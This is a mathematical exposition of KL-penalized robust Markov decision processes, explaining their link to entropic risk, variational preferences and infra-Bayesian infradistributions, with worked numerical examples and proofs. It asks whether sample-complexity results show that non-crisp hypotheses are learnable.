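# KL-penalized robust Markov decision processes as learnable variational and non-crisp hypotheses

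## Background: decision processes, robust models and what counts as learning

A KL-penalized robust Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step without fully trusting its best guess about how its actions lead to outcomes. The agent scores each plan as if an opponent could replace that guess with any other set of probabilities to make the score as low as possible. The score includes an added penalty that grows with the size of the change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the penalty raises the agent's score, the opponent makes only the changes that do more harm to the agent than the penalty offsets.

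Robust models of this kind are studied in operations research and reinforcement learning theory. Engineers often train a controller in a simulator and then run it somewhere that behaves differently, and a controller that allows for the difference should be less affected by it. In decision theory, the one-step version of the formula is a case of variational preferences. It is also an infradistribution, which replaces the probability distribution in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world.

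Theorists have proved bounds on how much data an agent needs to score well under a KL penalty. Do these bounds show that an agent can learn non-crisp hypotheses, which are infradistributions that cannot be expressed as the worst case over a set of probability distributions?

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s. It also has a transition kernel p, which gives a probability distribution p(·|s, a) over the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may randomize and may depend on the whole history; a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

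The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … ], starting from state s.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward about 69 steps away has half the weight of an immediate one. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). Many papers on learning instead use episodes of a fixed length H without discounting, and H then replaces the effective horizon.

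Finding the best policy looks like a search over an enormous space, because an action matters both for its immediate reward and for where it leads. Richard Bellman's equation breaks the search into one-step problems:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) }, with the sum over next states s′.

The best value of a state is the largest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted best value of what comes next. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, applying the right-hand side of this equation to two guesses at V shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated application finds it in a number of rounds proportional to the effective horizon, up to a logarithmic factor. Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every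 starting state. All this is planning, which assumes that the agent knows p.

### A game against nature

Usually the agent has only an estimate of p, and a policy that is excellent for the estimate may do badly under a kernel close by. A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with a set 𝒫 of plausible kernels and asks for the policy with the best worst case:

sup over π of inf over q in 𝒫 of V^π under kernel q.

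Theorists read the formula as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent, by custom "nature", picks the kernel.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a three-state example that shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set matters. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0. Either way, the agent returns to the start one step later. The agent does not know which action is which, and nature fixes this before play begins. A stationary policy can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability on every visit, for a worst-case value of about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe the result, and take the right action from then on, which raises the worst-case value to about 4.29.

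If we enlarge the set so that nature may also choose the kernel halfway between the two, it can make each action lead to the good state half the time. The agent then has nothing to find out, and every policy earns 2.37. If nature may set the odds for each action separately, it can send both actions to the bad state, and the value falls to zero.

That last enlargement is (s,a)-rectangularity: nature chooses the next-state distribution at each state-action pair without regard to its choices at any other pair. Under the weaker condition of s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately at each state but may have to link the actions there, as in the original example. These assumptions make nature stronger and the agent more pessimistic, and theorists adopt them for tractability. Without any such condition, Grand-Clément shows, even deciding whether the worst-case value of one fixed policy falls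 below a given number can be NP-hard, so that nobody expects a fast general method. With it, nature faces an ordinary MDP of its own, in which its "actions" are transition probabilities and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. The robust problem then has a Bellman equation too:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · inf over q in 𝒫(s, a) of E_q[V] },

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions open to nature at that pair and E_q[V] is the average of V(s′) when s′ follows q. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, credit the proof to Iyengar in 2005.

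### A set with a wall, or a price without one

For a single state-action pair, the inner minimum values the step under the worst distribution in 𝒫(s, a). A closed convex set of probability distributions used this way is called a credal set, and the maxmin rule ranks options by their lowest expected value over the set. For a single gamble, adding mixtures to the set doesn't change this lowest value, because expected value is linear in the distribution and a mixture of two distributions therefore never gives a lower expectation than the worse of the two. Over many steps, convexity can matter, as in the halfway kernel example.

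Most robust models build 𝒫(s, a) around a nominal kernel p, the reference model from which they measure departures. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence of nature's distribution q from p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Moving a fair coin to 90% heads costs about 0.37 in natural-log units. The order of the arguments matters, since the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 0.51. It is infinite if q gives weight to an outcome that p rules out, so nature can make a rare transition common but cannot invent a new one.

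A KL-ball robust MDP turns the divergence into a wall. Nature may choose any distribution within radius ρ of the nominal one, and the inner minimum of the Bellman equation becomes

inf { E_q[V] : KL(q‖p) ≤ ρ }.

A KL-penalized robust MDP turns it into a price. Nature may choose any distribution at all, and the agent's score goes up by λ per unit of divergence:

inf over all q of { E_q[V] + λ KL(q‖p) }.

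The ball is a credal set, so the first expression is the maxmin rule. The second expression has no such set, and how far nature moves from p depends on the size of the payoffs. If every payoff is divided by a hundred, a given departure from p does a hundredth of the damage but incurs the same penalty, so nature stays closer to p. Under the ball, nature still moves to the edge wherever the radius binds, however small the payoffs are.

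The ball and penalty versions are still closely related. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) switched to the penalty because solving the ball version by stochastic gradient steps runs into unbounded gradients. They proved that for every radius ρ some weight λ gives the same optimal value, and that for every λ some ρ does. This doesn't settle the question about non-crisp hypotheses by letting us replace each penalty with a ball, because the theorem equates only the optimal value from one given starting distribution. Two models with the same optimal value can still rank other policies differently or have different optimal values from another starting point.

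The penalty weight λ sets how heavily nature is penalized for departing from p. As λ grows, nature keeps closer to p, and in the limit the agent faces the ordinary MDP. As λ shrinks to zero, the agent's score for the step falls to the worst outcome that p allows. The risk parameter is β = 1/λ, so a large β means a lightly penalized adversary and a cautious agent. The name "risk parameter" comes from entropic risk, a formula from finance and economics that the penalized minimum equals. Yang and colleagues write λ for the weight, while He and colleagues write β for it, so a large β in their paper means a heavily penalized adversary. He and colleagues also list other names for the penalized model, including "soft", "regularized" and "penalized".

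KL-regularized reinforcement learning, as Liu (2026) defines it in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, penalizes the divergence of the agent's policy from a reference policy and leaves the transition probabilities fixed. A KL-penalized robust MDP instead penalizes nature's changes to the transition probabilities. A single objective can contain both penalties, as in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025).

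### Measuring what an agent has learned

Learning begins where the agent does not know p and has to work from observed transitions. Theorists measure success in two main ways. Sample complexity is the number of transitions that an algorithm needs so that, with probability at least 1−δ, it returns a policy whose value lies within ε of the best. For ordinary MDPs with S states and A actions, and with a simulator to query, the answer is about

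S·A / ( (1−γ)³ ε² ),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, a result that Liu takes as the benchmark for regularized problems. Halving the tolerated error costs four times the data, and doubling the effective horizon costs eight times. The same figure is a useful yardstick for the penalized bounds, where the thing to watch is what β adds, and in particular whether the dependence on β and the horizon stays polynomial or turns exponential.

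Regret is the sum, over all rounds so far, of the gap between what the best policy would have achieved and what the agent achieved. It is a suitable measure for an agent that has to perform while it learns. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap goes to zero, and theorists count that as learning.

Both measures depend on how "value" is defined, and the choice matters for robust models. He and colleagues sum, over the episodes, the best penalized value minus the penalized value of the policy the agent played. This penalized-value regret leaves out the reward the agent collected, so it can be low whether the agent's run was lucky or unlucky. Work on learning with credal sets instead compares the reward received with the worst-case value guaranteed under the hypothesis.

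The source of the data matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues organize the theory of reinforcement learning around three sources, and the robust literature has adopted all three. With a simulator, or generative model, the agent can sample transitions from any state-action pair as often as it likes, without having to reach the state first. With a logged dataset, it has a fixed record of someone else's behaviour and cannot collect more, even if some state-action pairs are missing. The third source is the agent's own experience as it acts in the environment. It must then balance exploring against earning reward, since it learns nothing about states it never visits. Robustness makes this harder, because a changed environment may send the agent to states it hardly ever reaches under p. He and colleagues show that learning can then become exponentially difficult.

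In the robust versions of all three settings, the samples come from the nominal kernel p, which is fixed. Nature is an opponent only in the formula for the score and does not affect the data. The agent can therefore learn by estimating p from the samples and computing how nature would change it.

Under the fourth source, the environment may differ from every single kernel in the agent's class, because nature may choose the transition probabilities afresh at each step and in response to what has happened so far. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, this means nature may switch the two actions between visits. The policy with memory tosses its coin and settles on the action that proved right, but from then on nature sends that action to the bad state every time, and the policy ends with an average of 0.45. The policy that tosses a coin on every visit still gets 2.37, as long as nature has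 to commit before the coin lands. Because there is no single true kernel, no amount of data could identify one, and the most the agent can ask for is the value that its hypothesis guarantees against everything nature is free to do.

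## One gamble: the KL penalty as entropic risk, variational preference and infradistribution

Most of what separates a penalty from a credal set already shows in a single gamble. According to the agent's nominal distribution p, the gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 0.9. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 (so β = 2), the agent scores the payoff X at the minimum over all distributions μ of

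E_μ[X] + λ KL(μ‖p).

If nature leaves p alone, the score is 0.9. If nature makes the agent lose for certain, the expected payoff drops to 0, but the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.303 and the penalty raises the score to 1.151, which is worse for nature than leaving p alone. The minimum is reached between these two choices, and an exact formula gives it.

### The minimum in closed form

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes x, each with p(x) > 0, since nature cannot use an outcome that p rules out. Define a number Z and a distribution μ* by

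Z = E_p[exp(−X/λ)] and μ*(x) = p(x) · exp(−X(x)/λ) / Z.

Compared with p, μ* puts less weight on outcomes with high payoffs and more on outcomes with low ones. Now take any distribution μ and expand its divergence from μ*:

λ KL(μ‖μ*) = λ Σ μ(x) log( μ(x)/p(x) ) + λ Σ μ(x) ( X(x)/λ + log Z )

= λ KL(μ‖p) + E_μ[X] + λ log Z.

Moving one term across gives

E_μ[X] + λ KL(μ‖p) = −λ log Z + λ KL(μ‖μ*).

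The left side is the agent's score when nature picks μ. On the right, only the last term depends on μ, and it is zero at μ = μ* and positive everywhere else, so nature does best at μ*. Therefore

min over μ of { E_μ[X] + λ KL(μ‖p) } = −λ log E_p[exp(−X/λ)].

With β = 1/λ, the right side is −(1/β) log E_p[exp(−βX)], the entropic risk value of X. An agent with utility −exp(−βx) that fully trusts p would be indifferent between the gamble and receiving this amount for certain.

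For the gamble, Z = 0.9·e⁻² + 0.1 ≈ 0.222, and the value is −0.5 · log 0.222 ≈ 0.753. Nature lowers the probability of winning from 0.9 to 0.9·e⁻²/Z ≈ 0.549. The expected payoff is then 0.549 and the penalty is about 0.204, which add up to 0.753. The identity also gives how much any other choice by nature would raise this total. For example, leaving p unchanged raises it by λ KL(p‖μ*) ≈ 0.147, from 0.753 to 0.9.

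### Doubling the prize

Under the worst case of a set of distributions, a gamble with twice the prize is worth exactly twice as much. With the penalty it isn't. This is what happens to the gamble when the prize changes and p and λ stay as they were:

| Prize | Nature's probability of winning | Expected payoff under it | Penalty | Value | Value per unit of prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.898 | 0.00898 | 0.00001 | 0.00899 | 0.899 |
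| 1 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 0.283 | 0.792 | 1.075 | 0.538 |
| 10 | below 0.0000001 | about 0 | 1.151 | 1.151 | 0.115 |

Doubling the prize from 1 to 2 raises the value to 1.075, well short of double the original value, 1.506. For tiny prizes, nature barely changes the odds, and the value is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. For large prizes, nature makes the agent lose almost surely, and the value approaches but never exceeds −λ log 0.1 ≈ 1.151, where 0.1 is the original probability of winning nothing.

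If the agent receives an extra c whatever happens, exp(−c/λ) factors out of the expectation and the value rises by exactly c. For example, the gamble plus a sure payment of 1 is worth 1.753, and nature's best reply is still 0.549.

No credal set gives both 0.753 and 1.075. A credal set that values the prize of 1 at 0.753 must have 0.753 as its lowest probability of winning, so it values the prize of 2 at 1.506. A KL ball of radius 0.408 around p has the same worst-case winning probability, 0.549, as the penalty does when the prize is 1. But nature makes the same choice from the ball for both prizes, so the ball values the prize of 1 at 0.549 and the prize of 2 at 1.098.

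### Every well-behaved value has a penalty

The KL divergence is one penalty among many, and a theorem from mathematical finance identifies all the valuations that some penalty can produce. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, state it for convex risk measures. A convex risk measure σ assigns a number to each payoff function V, with larger numbers for riskier payoffs, subject to three conditions. A payoff that is at least as high in every outcome is no riskier, adding a sure amount m lowers the risk by m, and the risk of a mixture of two payoff functions is at most the same mixture of their risks. By the theorem, these conditions hold exactly when there is a penalty D on probability distributions with

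σ(V) = sup over μ of { −E_μ[V] − D(μ) }.

Negating the risk σ gives a value h(V) = −σ(V), and the formula becomes h(V) = inf over μ of { E_μ[V] + D(μ) }, which has the same form as the penalized score. Zhang and colleagues give the entropic risk measure as their example, with D(μ) = (1/β) KL(μ‖p).

For finitely many outcomes the proof is short. Let D(μ) be the supremum of h(W) − E_μ[W] over all payoff functions W. Then h(V) ≤ E_μ[V] + D(μ) for every μ by definition, so it remains to find a μ that gives equality. Since h is concave, its graph has a supporting hyperplane at V, so there is a vector m with h(W) ≤ h(V) + m·(W − V) for all W. The entries of m are nonnegative because h is monotone, and they sum to 1 because adding a constant to V changes h by the same constant. So m is a probability distribution, and rearranging the inequality shows that D(m) = h(V) − E_m[V], as required.

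The vector m is nature's reply to V. In the gamble m is μ*, so the worst-case probability is also the rate at which the agent's value rises with the prize. Raising the prize by a small amount raises the value by 0.549 times that amount.

The same construction shows which penalties amount to credal sets. Suppose h also scales, so that h(aV) = a·h(V) for every a ≥ 0. Replacing W by aW then multiplies h(W) − E_μ[W] by a, so the supremum D(μ) doesn't change when multiplied by any positive number, and it must be 0 or infinite. Nature can then choose any distribution with D = 0 without penalty and can't choose any other. A penalty with a finite positive value, such as the 0.204 in the gamble, comes from an h that doesn't scale.

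### Variational preferences

Economists reached the same formula by starting from conditions on an agent's choices. They wanted to explain behaviour such as that in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. Expected utility can't explain this with any single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, because indifference between the colours would make that probability one half, the same as for the known urn.

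The usual framework has two kinds of uncertainty. An act assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known odds, and the agent takes ordinary expected utility over the known odds but may distrust any single distribution over the states. Mixing two acts half and half means that a fair coin decides, in every state, which act's lottery the agent gets. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterized the preferences that rank acts f by

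V(f) = min over μ of { E_μ[u(f)] + c(μ) },

where u is a utility function and c, the ambiguity index, is a cost attached to each distribution over states. These are the variational preferences. The cost is nonnegative and convex, and some distribution has cost zero.

Their axioms differ in one place from those of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who had axiomatized the maxmin rule for credal sets in 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed certainty independence, which says that an agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant. The penalized agent violates this. With u(x) = x, it values the gamble with prize 2 at 1.075, so it takes a sure 1.4 instead. If both options are mixed half and half with a sure 0, the choice in expected utility terms is between a gamble with prize 1 and a sure 0.7. The agent now takes the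 gamble, which it values at 0.753.

Maccheroni and colleagues kept a weaker axiom, weak certainty independence. If the agent prefers f to g when both are mixed with the same constant in the same proportion, it still does when another constant replaces the first and the proportion stays the same. When the sure 0 in the example becomes a sure 1, both options gain 0.5 (1.253 against 1.2), and the preference stands. Under certainty independence, rescaling or shifting payoffs doesn't change the agent's choices. The weak axiom guarantees this only for shifts, so the cost function can take values other than zero and infinity.

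The two theories share the other axioms. Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, an act that is better in every state is better overall, and an agent that is indifferent between two acts finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2023) derives the representation from the algebraic Hahn–Banach theorem, a general version of the supporting-hyperplane argument above, without a topology on the space of acts.

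### What singles out the KL penalty

Variational preferences with c(μ) = λ KL(μ‖p) were in use before anyone axiomatized them. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced them into macroeconomics in 2001, as multiplier preferences, to model agents who have a best guess about the economy but worry that it is wrong. They also studied the version with a KL ball, but applied work has mostly used the penalty because it is easier to compute with.

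Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful axiom would single out the KL case. They compared it to the Cobb–Douglas function in consumer theory, a convenient formula with no distinctive behaviour behind it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki 2007, published in *Econometrica* in 2011) showed that a variational preference is a multiplier preference exactly when it also satisfies three of Leonard Savage's axioms for subjective expected utility. The sure-thing principle (P2) makes the ranking of two acts independent of what they pay in states where they agree. Under P4, the event an agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. P6 is a continuity condition that lets the agent divide the states into events too unlikely to reverse a strict preference. The theorem therefore needs a richer set of states than the two outcomes of the gamble,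 although the formula itself doesn't.

The KL penalty follows from these axioms together, though none of them involves KL divergence. Under Savage's axioms, the agent ranks acts by E_p[φ(u(f))], where p is a single distribution and φ is an increasing function of utility. Weak certainty independence then requires that adding a constant to every utility never changes the ranking. Only linear and exponential functions φ have that property, and uncertainty aversion narrows these to the linear function and −exp(−u/λ). The linear function gives ordinary expected utility, the case of infinite λ. The exponential gives the entropic formula, which is equivalent to the KL penalty by the duality proof.

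By this derivation, as Strzalecki points out, if the agent faces only gambles on states, with no lotteries of known odds, a multiplier preference is equivalent to expected utility with a more concave utility function. The agent with linear utility and λ = 0.5 makes the same choices among such gambles as an agent who trusts p completely and has utility −exp(−2x). An observer who sees only these choices can't tell distrust of the model from dislike of risk, and so can't tell whether the agent holds a non-crisp belief or an ordinary one.

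Lotteries with known odds distinguish the penalized agent from an agent with exponential utility and full trust in p. Let a winning bet be worth 1 in utility, and let both agents think each colour equally likely in Ellsberg's unknown urn. With λ = 0.5, the penalized agent values a bet on the known urn at 0.5 and a bet on the unknown urn at −0.5 · log(0.5·e⁻² + 0.5) ≈ 0.283, while the other agent values the two bets equally. Strzalecki proposes estimating the utility function from choices among known lotteries, then using the gap between the two bets to measure λ, with a bigger gap meaning a smaller λ.

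### Infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism uses a more general object than a distribution with a cost. Its building block is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure on the outcomes, which assigns them nonnegative weights that need not sum to 1, and b is a nonnegative constant. The pair gives a payoff function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. We can think of b as utility that the agent gets regardless of what it does. An infradistribution is a set H of such pairs, and it values f at

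h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of { m(f) + b }.

The set H must be convex and closed, and if it contains (m, b), it must also contain (m, b′) for every b′ > b. Adding these pairs changes no value, because the value is an infimum over H and a larger constant never lowers it. The measures in H must lie within a compact set. H must also be normalized, so that a sure payoff of 0 has value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 has value 1.

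An infradistribution can equivalently be defined through the functional h, and the two definitions are in one-to-one correspondence. The functional must be monotone, concave, normalized and Lipschitz (a small change in payoffs changes the value by at most a fixed multiple of that change). Up to an arbitrarily small error, h(f) must also depend only on the values of f on some compact set of outcomes. The original theory allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1, but the later version used here allows any bounded continuous payoff function.

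What sets one infradistribution apart from another is its minimal points, the pairs (m, b) in H whose b is as low as H permits for that m. Three properties sort them:

- h is homogeneous if h(af) = a·h(f) for every a ≥ 0, which holds exactly when every minimal point has b = 0.
- h is C-additive if h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c, which holds exactly when every minimal point has a measure with total weight 1.
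- h is crisp if it is both, so that its minimal points are probability distributions with no constant attached. A crisp infradistribution is a credal set.

The entropic functional h(f) = −λ log E_p[exp(−f/λ)] on a finite set of outcomes is an infradistribution because it satisfies each condition in the definition. It is monotone because raising f anywhere lowers exp(−f/λ) there and so cannot lower h. By the duality formula, h is a minimum of the functions E_μ[f] + λ KL(μ‖p), each of which is linear in f plus a constant, so h is concave. Substituting constants gives h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. For the Lipschitz condition, if f and f′ never differ by more than d, then f ≤ f′ + d, so monotonicity and h(f′ + d) = h(f′) + d give h(f) ≤ h(f′) + d. The same argument works with f and f′ exchanged. The compactness condition holds because a finite set of outcomes is compact.

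The set form is

H = { (μ, b) : μ a probability distribution and b ≥ λ KL(μ‖p) },

which is closed and convex because the KL divergence is lower semicontinuous and convex in μ. It includes (p, 0), the only pair with b = 0, and this is the pair that makes H normalized. The minimal points are (μ, λ KL(μ‖p)) for every μ that p allows.

Nothing else belongs in H. Under the correspondence between the two forms, H contains a pair (m, b) exactly when b ≥ h(f) − m(f) for every payoff function f. If the weights of m don't sum to 1, a large constant payoff, positive or negative, makes the right side arbitrarily large, so no finite b satisfies the inequality. If m is a probability distribution μ, the identity from the duality proof makes the right side equal to λ KL(μ‖p) − λ KL(μ‖μ*), where μ* is nature's reply to f. Its supremum over f is λ KL(μ‖p), so b must be at least that large. The payoff function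 f = −λ log(μ/p) attains the supremum if μ gives every outcome some weight, and suitable sequences of payoff functions approach it if not.

Every minimal point has total weight 1, so h is C-additive. Most minimal points have b > 0, including the worst case in the gamble, which pairs the distribution (0.549, 0.451) with b = 0.204. So h is non-crisp, and it isn't homogeneous, as the doubled prize showed. Both still hold when payoffs are restricted to between 0 and 1, as in the original theory, because a prize of 0.5 is worth 0.421, which is more than half of 0.753, the value of a prize of 1.

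### What a non-crisp hypothesis guarantees

A crisp hypothesis is easy to read as a claim about the world: the true distribution lies in the set. If the claim is true, the agent's expected payoff is at least the value it computed. If it's false, the hypothesis gives the agent no assurance at all. With a penalty there is no set to be in or out of, and the assurance depends on where the true distribution lies. For every distribution μ and every payoff function f,

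E_μ[f] ≥ h(f) − λ KL(μ‖p),

which is the duality formula rearranged. In the gamble, the penalty guarantees 0.753 if p is right and less as the truth moves away from p. The ball of radius 0.408 gives one flat guarantee up to its edge:

| True probability of winning | KL from p | Guarantee from the penalty | Guarantee from the ball | Actual expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.753 | 0.549 | 0.9 |
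| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.731 | 0.549 | 0.8 |
| 0.549 | 0.408 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| 0.3 | 1.033 | 0.237 | none | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.758 | −0.126 | none | 0.1 |

For this gamble the penalty does at least as well as the ball everywhere, because the table pairs it with the ball that has the same worst case. At that worst case, the two guarantees are equal and exact. When the true probability of winning is below about 0.16, the penalty's guarantee is negative, which makes it useless because the payoff can't be less than 0.

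The word "crisp" comes from fuzzy set theory, where membership in a set comes in degrees. A non-crisp C-additive infradistribution works as a fuzzy set of distributions, in which p is a full member and other distributions belong less the further they are from p.

This makes it harder to say what would show a non-crisp hypothesis to be wrong. The inequality above is a theorem that holds for every p, λ and μ, so no observation could contradict it, although the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful when the actual distribution is far enough from p. There is also no obvious fact that would make one value of λ correct. If two agents have the same p but different values of λ, both of their guarantees are true. The guarantee with the larger λ is higher near p and falls faster away from it. Samples from p help the agent estimate p but don't tell it which λ to use. That choice expresses how the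 agent wants its losses to depend on its errors. A fair measure of regret for such a hypothesis will therefore have to account for how far the actual distribution is from p.

### Updating a credal set

Infra-Bayesianism needs the constants b because credal sets don't stay credal sets when the agent learns something.

Suppose an agent will either get a signal or not. If it does, it can bet 1 on an event W or take a sure 0.3. If it doesn't, it receives 1 regardless. Its credal set contains all mixtures of two distributions:

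| | Signal and W | Signal and not W | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second distribution | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Before the signal, the plan to bet is worth the smaller of 0.4 + 0.5 and 0.1 + 0.6, which is 0.7. The plan to take the sure 0.3 is worth the smaller of 0.15 + 0.5 and 0.12 + 0.6, which is 0.65, so the agent plans to bet. When the signal arrives, the agent updates in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution on it. The probability of W becomes 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.25 under the second. The bet is now worth 0.25 in the worst case, so the agent takes the sure 0.3. It abandons its plan even though it had already allowed for this signal when it made the plan.

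Conditioning each distribution separately discards the fact that the second distribution made the signal less likely (0.4 against 0.5) and gave the agent more when there was no signal (0.6 against 0.5). With a single distribution this wouldn't matter, because the payoff without a signal adds the same amount to every plan and so doesn't affect which plan is best. With several, that payoff affects which distribution is the worst case for a given plan. The infra-Bayesian update keeps both pieces of information. It restricts each measure to the event observed, puts the payoff from outside the event into the constant b, subtracts from every b the largest amount that leaves no value negative, and rescales so that a certain payoff of 1 again has value 1.

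Here the rescaling doubles everything. The first distribution becomes the weights (0.8, 0.2) with b = 0, and the second becomes the weights (0.2, 0.6) with b = 0.2. The bet is now worth the smaller of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.4, and the sure 0.3 is worth 0.3, so the agent sticks to its plan. But the resulting belief is non-crisp, because halving the bet's prize lowers its value to 0.3, not 0.2. Adding a sure 1 to the original bet raises its value to 1.2, not 1.4, so the belief isn't C-additive either.

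It therefore differs in kind from the KL penalty, and a proof that agents can learn KL-penalized hypotheses wouldn't automatically cover it. The difference arises because the two distributions assign the signal different probabilities. When all members of a credal set assign the observed event the same probability, every updated measure has total weight 1, and the result is C-additive. It is then a collection of distributions, each with its own constant, as in a variational preference.

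We can even obtain the KL penalty this way. Toss a fair coin. On heads the agent plays the gamble, and nature sets the probability of winning by choosing μ. On tails the agent gets a side lottery that pays 2 with probability KL(μ‖p)/4 and nothing otherwise, so that nature's choice for the gamble also fixes the odds of the lottery. (The divergence is at most 2.303 here, so the odds never exceed 1.) All these joint distributions and their mixtures make up a credal set. Before the toss, any payoff function f on the gamble is worth

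min over μ of { ½ E_μ[f] + ½ · 2 · KL(μ‖p)/4 } = ½ · min over μ of { E_μ[f] + 0.5 · KL(μ‖p) }.

When the agent updates on the coin landing heads, the factor of one half cancels, and the value of f is the penalized value with λ = 0.5. The constant 0.204 in the gamble's worst case is then the average payoff of the side lottery that the agent would have played on tails.

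## Many steps: KL-penalized robust MDPs and recursive entropic risk

In a Markov decision process, every action is a gamble whose payoffs are the values of the states it may lead to. A KL-penalized robust MDP applies the one-step penalty to each of these gambles. Nature picks a next-state distribution q_t(·|s, a) for every time, state and action, and the agent looks for the policy that attains

sup over π of inf over q_0, q_1, … of E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + γλ KL( q_t(·|s_t, a_t) ‖ p(·|s_t, a_t) ) ) ].

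The penalty for the transition out of step t is discounted by γ^(t+1), the same factor applied to rewards in the next state.

### The penalized Bellman equation

Suppose V(s′) is the best penalized value from state s′ onwards. Taking action a in s is then worth the immediate reward plus γ times the penalized value of a gamble that pays V(s′), and the one-step duality formula replaces nature's minimum with a logarithm:

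Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over q of { E_q[V(s′)] + λ KL(q‖p(·|s, a)) }

= r(s, a) − γλ log E_p[ exp(−V(s′)/λ) ], with V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

If two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state, the logarithmic terms they produce also differ by at most d, by the Lipschitz property of the entropic value. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd, and taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase it. So the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it, as in an ordinary MDP.

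Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step. The agent stays there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves permanently to a state with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary value is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. With λ = 0.5, repeated substitution starting from 0 gives robust values of 1, 1.678, 1.913 and 1.956, converging to about 1.963. Nature lowers the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.151. In a single gamble with a prize of 1 and the same odds and λ, it lowers the probability of winning only to 0.549. The shift is larger in the many-step case because the future rewards add up to more than 1, and the same λ restrains nature less when more is at stake.

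### Why the recursion solves the original problem

Zhang and colleagues prove that the Bellman equation gives the optimal value of the original objective. This needs proof because the equation optimizes the current step with the value of later steps already fixed, while in the original objective the agent commits to a whole policy before nature moves. Their theorem covers every convex risk measure σ together with its penalty D. The soft robust MDP is the objective above with D in place of λ KL. The risk-sensitive MDP has no adversary, and its values solve V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − γσ(V) }, where σ measures the risk of V(s′) when s′ follows p(·|s, a). They prove that the two MDPs have the same optimal value and that every stationary policy has the same value in both.

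The proof is by induction on the number of steps h, with each new step added at the front of the game. For the upper bound, suppose the agent could choose its later actions after seeing nature's first move. This can only help the agent, so the extended game is worth at most the one-step formula applied to the h-step values. For the lower bound, the agent commits in advance to a policy for the later steps that is optimal in the h-step game. By the induction hypothesis, one policy is optimal from every state, so it remains optimal wherever nature's first move sends the agent. The extended game is therefore worth at least the same amount.

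The last step is to remove the cut-off. Stopping early never raises the value, because rewards and penalties are nonnegative. It lowers the value by at most γ^h/(1−γ), because nature could return to p after the cut, which adds no penalty and leaves only the later rewards. The difference therefore goes to zero as h grows.

The theorem also gives optimal strategies for the agent and nature. The agent can take any action that maximizes Q(s, a) in each state, without randomizing or using memory. Nature's best reply q* under the KL penalty multiplies each p(s′|s, a) by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, as for a single gamble. Nature may change its kernel from step to step but gains nothing by doing so.

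An actual environment need not play q*, and the recursion gives a guarantee for that case too. For any next-state distribution q, the one-step formula implies Q(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γ( E_q[V(s′)] + λ KL(q‖p(·|s, a)) ). Apply the same inequality to the V(s′) on the right, and so on down the trajectory. For every stationary policy π this gives

E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] ≥ V^π(s_0) − λ E[ Σ γ^(t+1) KL(q_t‖p) ].

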